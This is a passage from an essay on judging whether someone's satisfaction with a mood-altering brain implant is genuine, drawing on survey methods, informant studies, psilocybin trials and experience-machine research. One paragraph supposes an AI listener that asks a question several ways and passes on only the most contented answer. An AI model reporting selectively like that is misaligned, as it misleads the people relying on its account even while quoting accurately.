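The then-test tries to detect the first kind of shift. At the end of the year, someone asks Ruth to rate her life as it was before the implant, using the standards she has now. Suppose she says 3. The calculation is:

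recalibration = rating of the past now − rating given at the time = 3 − 5 = −2

adjusted change = rating of the present − rating of the past now = 8 − 3 = 5

The simple comparison shows an improvement of 3 points, and the then-test raises it to 5.

This method relies on Ruth's memory. People often reconstruct how they used to feel from how they feel now and from a theory about what must have happened in between. If Ruth believes the implant works, she may infer that she was miserable before it. She may also want her decision to have been worthwhile. Asking her separately what number she gave at the time would help. If she correctly remembers saying 5 but now thinks 3 would have been fairer, poor memory is a less likely explanation for the difference.

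The then-test has a deeper problem when an intervention acts on mood or motives, because it treats today's standards as the right ones for both ratings. That is reasonable after a training course, which is supposed to improve people's judgement. But if the implant has distorted Ruth's standards, the then-test applies the distorted standards to her past as well, which in this example makes the implant look better. The test also can't distinguish a change of standards from a change of priorities, since either could lower her opinion of her old life.

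Another method, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, doesn't rely on memory. Before the implant, Ruth could rate a few invented lives, such as that of a woman who sleeps well, watches television every evening and hasn't spoken to her brother for a year. If she gives that life a 3 before and a 7 afterwards, her standards have moved. The friend would then know to discount her 8, and could ask why she now rates that life higher.

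### Answers that begin with the question

Hiding and response shift are possible explanations only if Ruth has an opinion to report, and she may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the ratings developers use to train AI systems record no preference that existed before the question. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, partly to be cooperative. They distinguish these "non-attitudes" from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

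One participant rated the same exchange of greetings with an AI system 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests that asked for the same dangerous instructions in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between requests with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation.

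Someone with status quo bias may never have decided whether she likes her implant. She could easily give a favourable answer to a survey question about what she enjoys most, and an unfavourable one to a friend who asks what she misses, without having a settled view.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer at different times and to differently worded questions, and whether the answer predicts what they do. If Ruth's answers fluctuate, the friend should give them less weight. But steady answers don't prove satisfaction, because an implant that keeps her mood constant could also keep her answers constant. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that consistency checks can't detect someone who always understands a word in an unexpected way, as Ruth would if "happy" had come to mean "not worried" to her.

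### Choosing a confidant

A useful confidant should meet three conditions. She must keep what Ruth tells her from the employer, the company and anyone else who could make Ruth regret her honesty. She must not depend on the intervener, which rules out both a counsellor the company pays and a fellow user who earns discounts by recommending the device. And she must have known Ruth well before the implant.

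The first two conditions mainly deal with hiding. The third helps with altered standards, because an old friend can ask better questions. She might remind Ruth that she used to say she would rather be miserable than bored, and ask whether she still thinks so. A stranger could promise perfect secrecy but wouldn't know to ask that. (What the friend concludes for herself is a separate signal.)

Ruth's old cello teacher meets all three conditions. In one version of the story, Ruth gives the company 9 out of 10, because a lower score brings a phone call from the clinic and her employer likes to hear good news. She tells her teacher that nothing upsets her any more, but nothing pleases her much either, and she can't think why she would practise. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of satisfied people and 85% of inert people give the company a high score. Among those who do, 10% of the satisfied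 and 40% of the inert tell a confidant something similar. The likelihood ratios are 1.06 for the score and 0.25 for the private report. Together they lower the estimated probability that Ruth is satisfied from 50% to 21%, because of what she told her teacher.

In a second version, Ruth gives the company a 9 and sincerely tells her teacher in confidence that she has never been happier. But the implant has lowered her standards, and she now considers a day wonderful if nothing bothers her. With the same figures, 90% of satisfied people and 60% of inert people who praise the implant publicly also praise it privately, so her matching reports raise the estimate from 50% to 61%. That estimate is too high if the implant usually works by changing people's standards. If 88% of inert people who praise it publicly also sincerely praise it in private, the estimate rises only to 52%. The agreement is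 good evidence that Ruth isn't hiding anything, but her sincere reports reflect her lowered standards.

Ruth's teacher might still notice something by asking for details. Satisfied people can usually name things that annoy them, so the teacher could ask Ruth about the best and worst parts of last week and what she would change about the implant. If Ruth can't think of a best or worst part, her 9 out of 10 is less reassuring.

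### Manipulating the speaker or the listener

The crudest way to manipulate this signal is to penalize honesty, for example by giving discounts only to users who post good reviews. This distorts public reports, but a good confidant can still find out what the user thinks. An implant that directly makes Ruth feel content is harder to counter because it changes what she says both in public and in private. An intervener who knows that observers compare the two reports therefore has a reason to alter what people feel instead of pressuring them.

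The company could also influence whom Ruth confides in. It could offer her a free counsellor and describe him as independent, or introduce her to a lively group of other users. A year later, the people she trusts most might all have met her after the implant, so none of them would know what to ask.

The trusted listener might be an AI system, which people may find easier to talk to than a person. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologist Gale Lucas and her colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed that a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed that a person did. An AI system that had talked to Ruth for years before the implant might also have a fuller record of her earlier self than any friend would.

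But Ruth can't easily tell where her words go. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* reports that 12.3% of people in an American survey had withheld something from a clinician because they worried about the privacy or security of their medical records. An AI listener may keep a complete transcript, and if the company runs it, Ruth is confiding in the intervener. Software could also draw conclusions from what she leaves out. *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies* (2026), a focus group study, warns that systems for detecting deception in therapy could misinterpret self-protective silence.

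An AI listener could also exploit the fact that a question can shape its answer. Suppose a satisfied person gives a contented answer to a question 80% of the time, and an inert person with no settled opinion does so 40% of the time. A contented answer then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of satisfaction. Suppose the system asks in five different ways over a week and passes on only the most contented answer. If the answers are independent, nearly every satisfied person will give at least one contented answer, but so will 92% of inert people. The ratio falls to about 1.08, even though nobody has lied and the system has quoted Ruth accurately.

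Ruth could prevent some of this by choosing a system from a developer with no connection to the company, writing the questions herself before she gets the implant, and having the full transcript go only to her cello teacher. The company would then find it much harder to learn her secrets or select her answers, but it could still adjust the implant until she sincerely gave favorable ones.

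## Judgements by people who know the person

The company can adjust Ruth's implant until she sincerely says that she is happy, but the implant doesn't affect her cello teacher's judgement. If the teacher visits and finds Ruth in good spirits, but with dust on the cello case and a pile of unopened letters in the hall, she can draw her own conclusions, whatever Ruth tells her in confidence.

### What an informant can add

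Someone who knew Ruth before the implant can say what is normal for her. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease, Deep Brain Stimulation* describes Mr. R, a 66-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, about a year and a half after he began brain stimulation. A psychiatrist noted that he showed little emotion and said little, which a stranger could easily have taken for apathy. His wife explained that this was normal for him. A few weeks earlier, she had told his doctors that he was "not himself" because he was usually reticent and had become talkative.

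Informants also see behaviour that the person doesn't mention or doesn't mind. Portenoy's patient neglected her hygiene and her family while she stimulated herself all day, and her relatives almost certainly noticed.

The intervention also doesn't change the informant's standards. If the implant has led Ruth to call an uneventful day wonderful, her teacher will still think it uneventful. But if the teacher judges only by Ruth's cheerfulness, which the implant can produce directly, the teacher's opinion adds little to Ruth's own rating of 9 out of 10.

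### How closely informants agree with the person

*Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (Mõttus, Realo and colleagues, 2024) compared how 20,886 Estonian speakers rated their own life satisfaction with how someone who knew them, usually a partner, rated it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 samples found an average correlation of 0.42.

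If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 means that about 66% of the people in the more satisfied half by their own ratings are also in that half by informants' ratings. Guessing would place 50% of them there.

Some of the disagreement is noise from short questionnaires. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, people's scores on an eight-question loneliness scale correlated at 0.55 with their partners' ratings of them. Correcting for the scale's unreliability raised the correlation to 0.68.

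The correlation can't show who is mistaken when the two ratings differ. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) points out that well-being has no gold standard, which is why researchers compare self-ratings with informants' ratings. If Ruth and her teacher agree, they may both be right, or the same implant-induced cheerfulness may have misled them both. Some disagreement is also useful, because an informant whose verdict always matched Ruth's would add nothing.

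A correlation would also stay the same if informants rated everyone two points too low. For personality traits, at least, there seems to be no such general bias. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings and informant ratings were nearly the same.

The most serious limitation in Ruth's case is that these studies compare different people, whereas her teacher has to notice a change in one person. Life satisfaction is fairly stable. After correcting for measurement error, Mõttus and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.70 between people's satisfaction at two times about ten years apart, and find that personality traits predict satisfaction very well. So an informant could do well in such a study just by knowing that someone has always been gloomy. But after an intervention, a teacher who has always thought of Ruth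 as restless may go on describing her that way long after the implant has changed her.

### Observers in the psilocybin trials

Trials of psilocybin, the active drug in "magic mushrooms", provide evidence on whether people notice changes in someone they know. Griffiths, Richards and colleagues (2006), in *Psilocybin can occasion mystical-type experiences having substantial and sustained personal meaning*, gave 30 volunteers psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, a stimulant, in another, varying the order. Each volunteer named three adults who saw them regularly, and an interviewer telephoned these observers about two months after each session. The observers reported changes consistent with the lasting improvements that volunteers attributed to psilocybin. *Psilocybin occasioned mystical-type experiences*, a later trial that compared several doses, found the same consistency 14 months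 afterwards.

The most detailed figures come from *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* (Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a trial in 51 patients with life-threatening cancer who were also anxious or depressed. Each patient received a high dose and a very low dose of psilocybin about five weeks apart, in random order. Family members, friends and colleagues rated the patients from 1 to 10 on 13 items, including patience, humour, anxiety and compassion. The average total rose from 81.6 at the start to 93.8 five weeks after the second session, and was 94.4 at six months. These are large changes, slightly more than one standard deviation.

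By the time the observers gave their second ratings, however, every patient had taken both doses, so these ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from the high dose. The interviewers also reminded observers of their earlier scores, which may have encouraged them to look for a change. Although the interviewers told observers nothing about the study, a patient could have told her husband about it.

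Other evidence suggests that the observers were right about the improvement. Five weeks after the first session, before the two groups swapped doses, clinicians' ratings of depression had fallen by at least half for 92% of the high-dose group and 32% of the low-dose group. In a later trial with 75 healthy volunteers, the same team included a group that received only very low doses. After six months, observers reported more improvement in the two high-dose groups than in the very-low-dose group.

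Psilocybin doesn't always produce a lasting change for observers to notice. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, people who took it rated their own personality and symptoms no differently from a placebo group about one week and twelve weeks later.

These ratings would need some changes before they could detect inertia. Five of the 13 items in the cancer trial are inner peace, patience, low anxiety, little expression of anger, and forgiveness of others. An implant that stopped Ruth from minding anything could improve all five. Suppose she scored 6 on every item before the implant, a total of 78. If she then gained 3 points on each of those five items and lost 1 on each of the other eight, which include humour and mental flexibility, her total would rise to 85. That 7-point gain is more than half the average improvement among the cancer patients. An observer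 should look at the separate items, because the losses would not show in the total.

### Satisfied doctors, unhappy patients

Doctors can be more positive about a treatment than the person who received it. *Successful DBS* (Strothjohann, Holzinger and colleagues, 2016) describes five men with Parkinson's disease who were unhappy after deep brain stimulation, although their doctors reported considerable improvement.

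Three of the men had been misusing L-dopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, which some patients come to crave. Doctors reduced the dose for two of them after the operation. Both men then felt as though the drug had constantly worn off, even though stimulation had improved their symptoms. Their doctors could therefore be right that they moved better, even though the men were not mistaken about how they felt.

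The other two men had an anxiety disorder and what the clinicians called regressive behaviour. All five diagnoses attribute the problem to the patient. They may be correct, but a clinician who regards a treatment as a success has a reason to look for the cause in the patient first. An intervener could likewise attribute every user's unhappiness to the user.

One of the men who misused L-dopa gave entirely normal answers to a questionnaire about compulsive behaviour, but when the clinicians asked his wife, she described compulsive buying and hypersexual behaviour online that dated from before the operation. A doctor can measure a tremor in the clinic, but a wife is more likely to know about her husband's spending. It therefore matters who answers each question, and a surgeon's view of an operation is not a judgement of how the patient's life is going.

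### When outsiders underrate a life

Outsiders can also be too pessimistic. In 1999, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger described a "disability paradox", in which many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life even though most outsiders assume they live badly.

*Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life in Adults*, a study of autistic adults, found that informants gave lower ratings than the adults gave themselves. Informants' ratings averaged 63 out of 100 for psychological quality of life and 56 for social life, while self-ratings averaged 72 and 70. Ratings of the person's surroundings hardly differed. The two groups of people rated only partly overlap, since about 22 adults rated themselves and informants rated more than twice as many. But informants' ratings of the adults who could report for themselves didn't differ significantly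 from their ratings of the others, so the partial overlap may not explain the whole gap.

An outsider may underrate a disabled person's life by thinking mainly about what the person can't do, while the person is thinking about work, friends and dinner. Ruth's teacher could make the same mistake, because she thinks of Ruth mainly as someone who used to play the cello and may give too little weight to the garden or the choir. She would judge better after spending an ordinary Saturday with Ruth than after an hour in the room with the cello case.

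Yet an intervener could misuse the disability paradox to dismiss every worried friend as someone who doesn't understand. The gap between self-ratings and informants' ratings can be the same size whether a person has learned to live well or an intervention has lowered her standards.

### What raters saw in shelter dogs

A study of dogs shows how an impression can be partly right. In *Could Greater Time Spent Displaying Waking Inactivity in the Home Environment*, Harvey, Moesta and colleagues (2019) studied 57 dogs in seven British shelters. They suspected that dogs that spent more time awake but completely motionless might be in something like depression. To test this, they gave each dog a rubber toy full of chicken, biscuits and sausage for half an hour. A dog with a reduced capacity for pleasure should have shown less interest in it.

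Six people with experience of dogs watched clips of 14 of the dogs during this test and scored how "depressed", "bored" or "interested" each one seemed. They didn't know how active the dogs were at other times. Dogs with higher scores for "depressed" and "bored" tended to spend more time motionless in their pens.

For the other 43 dogs, the researchers measured interest in the toy directly. The more motionless dogs showed no loss of interest on any of the four measures. On one measure, the average length of each spell with the toy, they tended to show more interest, though this link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

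The raters had apparently noticed something real, because their impressions matched behaviour they hadn't seen. But "depressed" may have been the wrong word. Harvey and colleagues tentatively suggest boredom, which would fit a greater interest in the toy. They couldn't test this properly because they didn't offer the dogs neutral or unpleasant things, which Meagher and Mason had offered to mink. The study was also small, and the impressions and the main food test came from different dogs.

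If Ruth's friends say she seems depressed or content, an observer should ask what they saw. "She let me choose the film, the restaurant and the date" is more useful than either label, because someone else can check it or explain it differently.

### What informants want from the change

Informants may prefer the person after the change because he or she is easier to live with. In the first three months after Mr. R began stimulation, his wife noted that he was more helpful with chores, and his daughter compared him to a teenage boy. A survey of the family in the third month would probably have been favourable, but the case report treats this burst of energy as the first indication of harmful behavioural effects. About two months later, his wife reported angry outbursts, and he crushed his glasses so violently that he cut his face. His doctors moved the stimulation to a different part of the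 electrode, and two days later he reported that the anger had gone.

Relatives can also be right about a change without knowing its cause. When Mr. R later became paranoid and reckless, his family hid his guns. This time his doctors found no link with the stimulator's settings. They mainly blamed the stress of losing his job, along with heavy drinking and the progress of his disease.

Other informants may miss the person they used to know. A friend who spent years complaining with Ruth about work loses that companionship when Ruth stops, and may sincerely describe her as empty. Others judge by their own idea of a good life. The cello teacher presumably thinks it includes music, while Ruth's manager may think it includes being punctual and agreeable.

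A biased informant can still provide useful evidence, especially when she contradicts her bias. Suppose Ruth's manager prefers her calmer and says most people in her position are well, while her teacher misses their lessons and says few such people are well.

| What the observer hears | If satisfied | If inert | Likelihood ratio | Chance of satisfaction, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager says she is well | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |
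| Manager is worried | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Teacher says she is well | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Teacher is worried | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

The manager's approval is almost no evidence that Ruth is satisfied, though it would matter if he were worried. The teacher's worry matters less than her admission that Ruth seems happier without the cello. The observer should therefore ask all informants how the change has affected them before asking how Ruth is.

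### Better ratings

Blinding keeps informants' expectations from influencing their ratings. The company could implant the device in volunteers, leave half of the devices inactive for the first few months, and ask friends to rate everyone without knowing whose device was on. Blinding works less well when the effects are obvious. In the cancer trial, staff who sat with the patients guessed the size of the dose on a ten-centimetre line. Their guesses averaged 7.0 for the high dose and 1.7 for the low one, though they guessed 4 or less in more than 13% of high-dose sessions. Friends see much less than staff in the room, but they have months to work out whose device is on, and the volunteers may tell them.

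Using several informants helps because some of their errors cancel out. *An other perspective on personality* (2010), which combined ratings of 44,178 people, argues that researchers greatly underuse ratings by others. But each extra informant helps less than the one before. If informants agree with one another about as well as each agrees with the person, averaging three informants' ratings raises the correlation with self-ratings from 0.48 to 0.59. No number of informants could raise it above 0.69, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Four friends who all see Ruth at the same cheerful Sunday lunch will make much the same mistake, so it is better to ask a colleague, a neighbour, a relative and her teacher.

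Ratings made before the intervention show how an informant tends to rate. If the teacher gave Ruth's life a 4 before the implant and gives it a 4 now, the low score is no evidence of harm. An earlier rating can't correct a bias that the change creates, such as the manager's pleasure in a calmer employee. It also can't stop the informant's standards from drifting. Someone who sees Ruth every day may slowly get used to her doing less, and a cousin back from a year abroad may be the first to notice. Frequent short notes about what Ruth has started, refused or complained about would provide a record to compare with the cousin's impression.

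### Reaching the informants

Judgements by people who know Ruth are harder to manipulate than her own reports, because controlling her mood doesn't give an intervener control over her teacher's judgement. The easiest way to manipulate these judgements is to choose who gives them. The company could wait a year and then ask Ruth to name three people who know her well. She would probably name the friends who get on with her as she is now.

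Informants also select themselves, even when nobody is trying to influence the result. The analysis by Mõttus and colleagues left out 52,380 of the 73,266 Estonian speakers who completed the survey, mostly because no informant had sent in a report. Those left out were slightly less satisfied with their lives than those who remained. In the cancer trial, fewer than 6% of the scheduled observer ratings were missing, some because the observer had not been in contact with the patient. For Ruth, a rating missing for that reason could be the most important result. If she has stopped answering her oldest friend's calls, a survey that leaves out friends who no longer see her would miss that change.

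Ruth should therefore name her informants before she gets the implant, and an independent researcher should contact all of them a year later, including those who have lost touch. The company could still influence their judgements. It might send her family a cheerful weekly summary of her sleep and mood, or a leaflet explaining that loss of interest in old hobbies is a normal part of recovery. It might also learn that friends judge mostly by how she behaves around them, and raise the current when she is due to see them.

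Influencing a teacher, a neighbour and an estranged brother separately is more work than adjusting one device, and any of them might tell someone about the attempt. It would be easier if the company offered each of them a free implant, because it could then adjust the devices of those who accepted.

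## Hypothetical questions about life without the intervention

If Ruth's friends have implants too, an observer may have to ask Ruth herself, with her implant still running, what she would choose or think without it. Such hypothetical questions are easy and safe to ask, but Ruth has to answer them with a mind the implant has altered, so her answers may only reflect the alteration.

### Three ways to ask

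The simplest question is "Would you choose this again?" It treats the implant as something Ruth already has, so if she has status quo bias, she will probably say yes. She may also want to defend a decision she made a year ago.

The question "If you had never had it, would you want it?" makes life without the implant the status quo. Ruth has to imagine being restless, with no device in her head, and considering surgery. Status quo bias then counts against the implant, and some satisfied people will say no because an operation sounds frightening when they imagine not having had it.

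In a forced choice, the observer describes two lives, one with the implant and one without, and tells her that both would be new to her and begin tomorrow, and that she must pick one. This removes two causes of ordinary status quo bias, because neither life is what she gets by doing nothing and neither is something she would be giving up. The second cause matters because, as Weijers explains in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), people value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss.

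*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a choice of this kind from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments. Some people imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments, none of which they already held. Their answers show what people choose when no option is the status quo.

How much a forced choice reveals depends on how well it describes the two lives. The essay *contact with reality* argues that an informed comparison between a simulated life and its alternative requires knowing what the alternative offers. When asked about "life without the implant," Ruth might think of a bad night's sleep or a cello lesson, and her answer will depend on which one comes to mind.

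### The experience machine in reverse

The best-known hypothetical question about leaving a pleasant condition comes from a debate about whether only pleasure makes a life go well. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this as evidence that they care about more than how their lives feel. In one test, 84% of people refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

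The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that they were just reluctant to leave the life they knew. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they had been connected by mistake. They could stay connected or return to reality. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three groups, each told something different about their real lives.

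| What the students heard about their real life | Wanted to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value their status quo even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he names risk aversion as another possible influence. A forced choice doesn't remove risk aversion, because Ruth knows what life with the implant is like and can only guess what life without it would be like.

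Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, also summarises a rival explanation from a reply by the philosopher Basil Smith. Smith argues that people who stay may be holding on to things worth keeping, such as their friends and home, which would be reasonable and not a bias.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested part of this reply. He offered 140 people a permanent place in a machine, and 42% thought it best to accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought it best to accept. Relationships therefore seem to explain much of the reluctance to plug in. Ruth might likewise refuse to give up the implant because she met her closest friends in a choir she had been too restless to join before. The observer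 should ask about such relationships, or say in the forced choice that she would keep her friends in both lives.

Weijers had earlier designed a choice with no status quo. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must settle in one of them for good. The machine is much more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 54.5% of Weijers's 82 participants chose the machine for Boris, compared with 16% of another group who said they would enter Nozick's machine. Removing the status quo accounts for only part of this gap. By Weijers's breakdown, it added 12 percentage points, while choosing for a stranger added 12 and removing distracting details added 16.

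Rowland then changed the scenario so that Boris's two possible lives were equally happy, both were new, and he would die if he chose neither. This time 73 of 81 people chose reality. A strong preference can therefore survive without a default, which is why a forced choice is useful.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to say the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The objection is more serious for Ruth, because someone made indifferent by an implant will still pick a life if she has to. After Ruth chooses, the observer should ask how much she would mind getting the other life.

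### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to check an existing judgement for status quo bias. If people think that increasing something would be bad, we ask them whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. If they can't, we have a reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people would neither raise nor lower.

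Suppose Ruth says that a little more current would be bad for her, and so would a little less. She may have a good explanation, such as that her doctor spent six weeks trying different settings. Bostrom and Ord accept explanations of this kind, and also that the burdens or risks of making a change can justify leaving things alone. If Ruth can only say that the present setting feels right because it is the one she has, the observer learns little from her answer about how well the implant suits her.

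Bostrom and Ord note that the test gives less definite results for large changes than for small ones, because the best value is more likely to lie in a wide range than in a narrow one. Removing the implant altogether would be a large change, so the result would be less definite.

The test also detects only an attachment to the present amount of stimulation. If Ruth craved the stimulation, she would say that more current would be better, and she would pass. If she had stopped minding anything, she might say that either change would be fine, and she would pass then too.

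A second version, the double reversal test, could even give the wrong result. Ruth would imagine that an illness made her agitated and that the clinic raised the current to compensate, then say whether the clinic should lower it again once the illness passed. Under the test, a "no" is a strong reason to think that she would benefit from more calm even now. But an inert person might say no because she would leave any setting alone. The test would then support giving more current to someone the current had already made inert.

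### Answering with an altered mind

Ruth answers all of these questions in her present state. When she imagines life without the implant, she uses her present mood to judge how bad the restlessness would be, and her present motives to judge whether the music would be worth it. She may remember what that life was like or work it out, but she can't observe it directly by imagining it.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate how this affects the three questions. It assumes that half of inert people have only status quo bias, and that the implant has stopped the other half from minding anything. Each figure is the share of a group whose answer favours the implant.

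| Question | Satisfied | Inert: status quo bias | Inert: no longer minds | Likelihood ratio | Chance of satisfaction, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you choose this again? | 90% | 85% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| If you had never had it, would you want it? | 70% | 45% | 65% | 1.27 | 56% |
| Forced choice | 85% | 50% | 80% | 1.31 | 57% |

The forced choice helps because people with only status quo bias now split evenly. It is most informative if Ruth chooses the life without the implant, which would lower the estimate to 30%, compared with 40% for the same answer to either of the other questions. But if every inert person no longer minded, choosing the implant in a forced choice would have a ratio of just 1.06, about the same as leaving the undo button unused. Removing the default corrects a bias Ruth had before the implant, but doesn't correct any changes the implant made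 to her.

An intervener can influence all three answers through the wording. In De Brigard's study, 87% of students chose to stay in the simulation when the alternative was prison, and 50% when it was Monaco. The company could ask Ruth whether she would choose again to be free of her old anxiety, which makes the alternative sound bad. It could also remind her of her worst week before asking the "if you had never had it" question. A forced choice requires both descriptions to be written out, so a friend can check them for fairness, but the company could still give one of them all the vivid details.

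How an intervention works can also change people's answers. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted the experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that changed how they felt without changing what they perceived. The pill is much closer to Ruth's implant. According to the same article, the pill also presents a different choice, between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's situation, so its higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily a mistake.

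### Whether her reasons help

One reply to the objection is that the observer can learn more from Ruth's reasons than from a yes or no, including whether she answered the question asked. Among people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's test, 34% gave reasons that ignored the terms of the case, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Of the eight people who chose the machine in Rowland's study, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant, though the instructions ruled this out. If Ruth says she would keep the implant because taking it out would hurt, she hasn't yet compared the two lives.

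A more demanding test is to ask her to make the best case against the implant and describe what she has lost. Suppose she says that she used to lie awake composing furious letters to her brother, and that the anger was horrible but was also how she knew she missed him. She still thinks the calm is worth it. That answer shows that she remembers her old life, understands why someone might prefer it, and has weighed it against the new one. If she can't think of anything she lost in a year, she may have forgotten, or she may never have thought about it.

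However, people often don't know why they judge as they do. Weijers stresses that we can't introspect the causes of our intuitive judgements, so we have to reconstruct them afterwards. Ruth may sincerely give a plausible explanation for a preference that the current produced. An implant that stopped her from minding could also leave her knowledge intact, so she would list the cello, the ambition and her brother accurately but with indifference.

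It therefore helps to find out whether the losses matter to her. The observer could repeat the forced choice while changing what life without the implant contains. Would she give up the implant if her brother came back, or if her hands were good enough for the Bach suite? Would she keep it if that meant never hearing music again? De Brigard's students responded to a change of this sort, at least when the alternative was prison. If Ruth is satisfied, some alternative should still persuade her to give up the implant, even if it has to be much better. If she keeps the implant whatever the alternative offers, she may be indifferent to everything else or crave the stimulation.

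Suppose that, among people who pick the implant in the forced choice, 70% of the satisfied and 35% of the inert can describe their losses in detail and name one that would change their minds if it grew. Satisfied people would then be twice as likely as inert people to give such an answer, so it would raise the estimated probability that a person is satisfied from 57% to 72%.

An intervener could coach people to give these answers. The company's app might invite Ruth to "reflect honestly on the downsides" every month and help her phrase them. If coaching raised the share of inert people who pass from 35% to 65%, the estimate would reach only 58%. Coaching works less well on questions the company hasn't seen, especially ones about particular events that a friend also remembers.

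### Asking a model of the earlier Ruth

An observer could also use Ruth's messages, diaries and survey answers from before the implant to model the earlier Ruth and predict whether she would want the life Ruth has now.

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who can no longer decide for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the "counterfactual question" of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Relatives usually have to answer the counterfactual question, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* says they are often inaccurate. Earp and colleagues have proposed using a language model trained further on the patient's own digital records, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* criticises this idea.

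Some tests of such models look encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues that built models from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The models predicted people's answers to a general social survey 83% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But models given only each person's demographic details reached 74%, and the interview models reached only 66% on economic games. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which built models from people's answers to more than 500 questions, reports 88% on the same kind of measure.

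Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the people in that dataset 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with those of a model of that person. The accuracy they found is equivalent to an average error of about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. A model given no information about the person would be off by about 1.6 points, and one given only 14 demographic facts was as accurate as the full model. The correlation between people's answers and their models' answers averaged 0.20. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would place about 56% of people in the correct half of the group, compared with 50% by guessing.

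Kinzinger and Hartmann did better using existing records. They built models of 500 people from a long-running German survey, and their best correlation was 0.59, which would put about 70% of people in the correct half. Their test questions came from the same survey as the records, which may have made them easier to predict than Peng's new questions. The question about Ruth's implant is more like Peng's, since her old messages probably contain nothing like it.

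*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce individual personalities, and found that the models' output mostly stayed close to what one would expect of people in general, even when their average error was low. Suppose most restless people of fifty-one would welcome some calm. A model that relied on this would favour the implant whether or not the earlier Ruth would have, and it would be least accurate about whatever made her unusual. It might still mention the cello and her brother in every answer. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a model's output can seem plausible and personal without matching the individual's answers.

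Even a perfect model of the earlier Ruth couldn't show whether she would have changed her mind for good reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. The model's answer is also another interpretation of her earlier values, so an observer who has already compared her life with the page she wrote shouldn't count it as separate evidence.

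If the company built the model, it could leave out Ruth's angriest diaries, include messages she sent after the operation, or ask the model the question fifty times and report the answer it liked best. To guard against this, Ruth could answer a hundred varied questions before the implant and give half of the answers to the model's builder and the other half to her cello teacher. The teacher could then check whether the model predicts the withheld answers better than a model given only Ruth's age, sex and job. If it doesn't, the observer should ignore the model's answers about the implant.

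## Asking while the intervention is switched off

When an intervention can be suspended, an observer may not need a model of the earlier person, because they can switch it off and ask. Dutch doctors did this with the man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation made him manic. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues report that he was 62 and had been receiving stimulation for three years. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his parkinsonism became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017) that the margin between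 too little current and too much had shrunk as his disease progressed, until no setting in between was acceptable.

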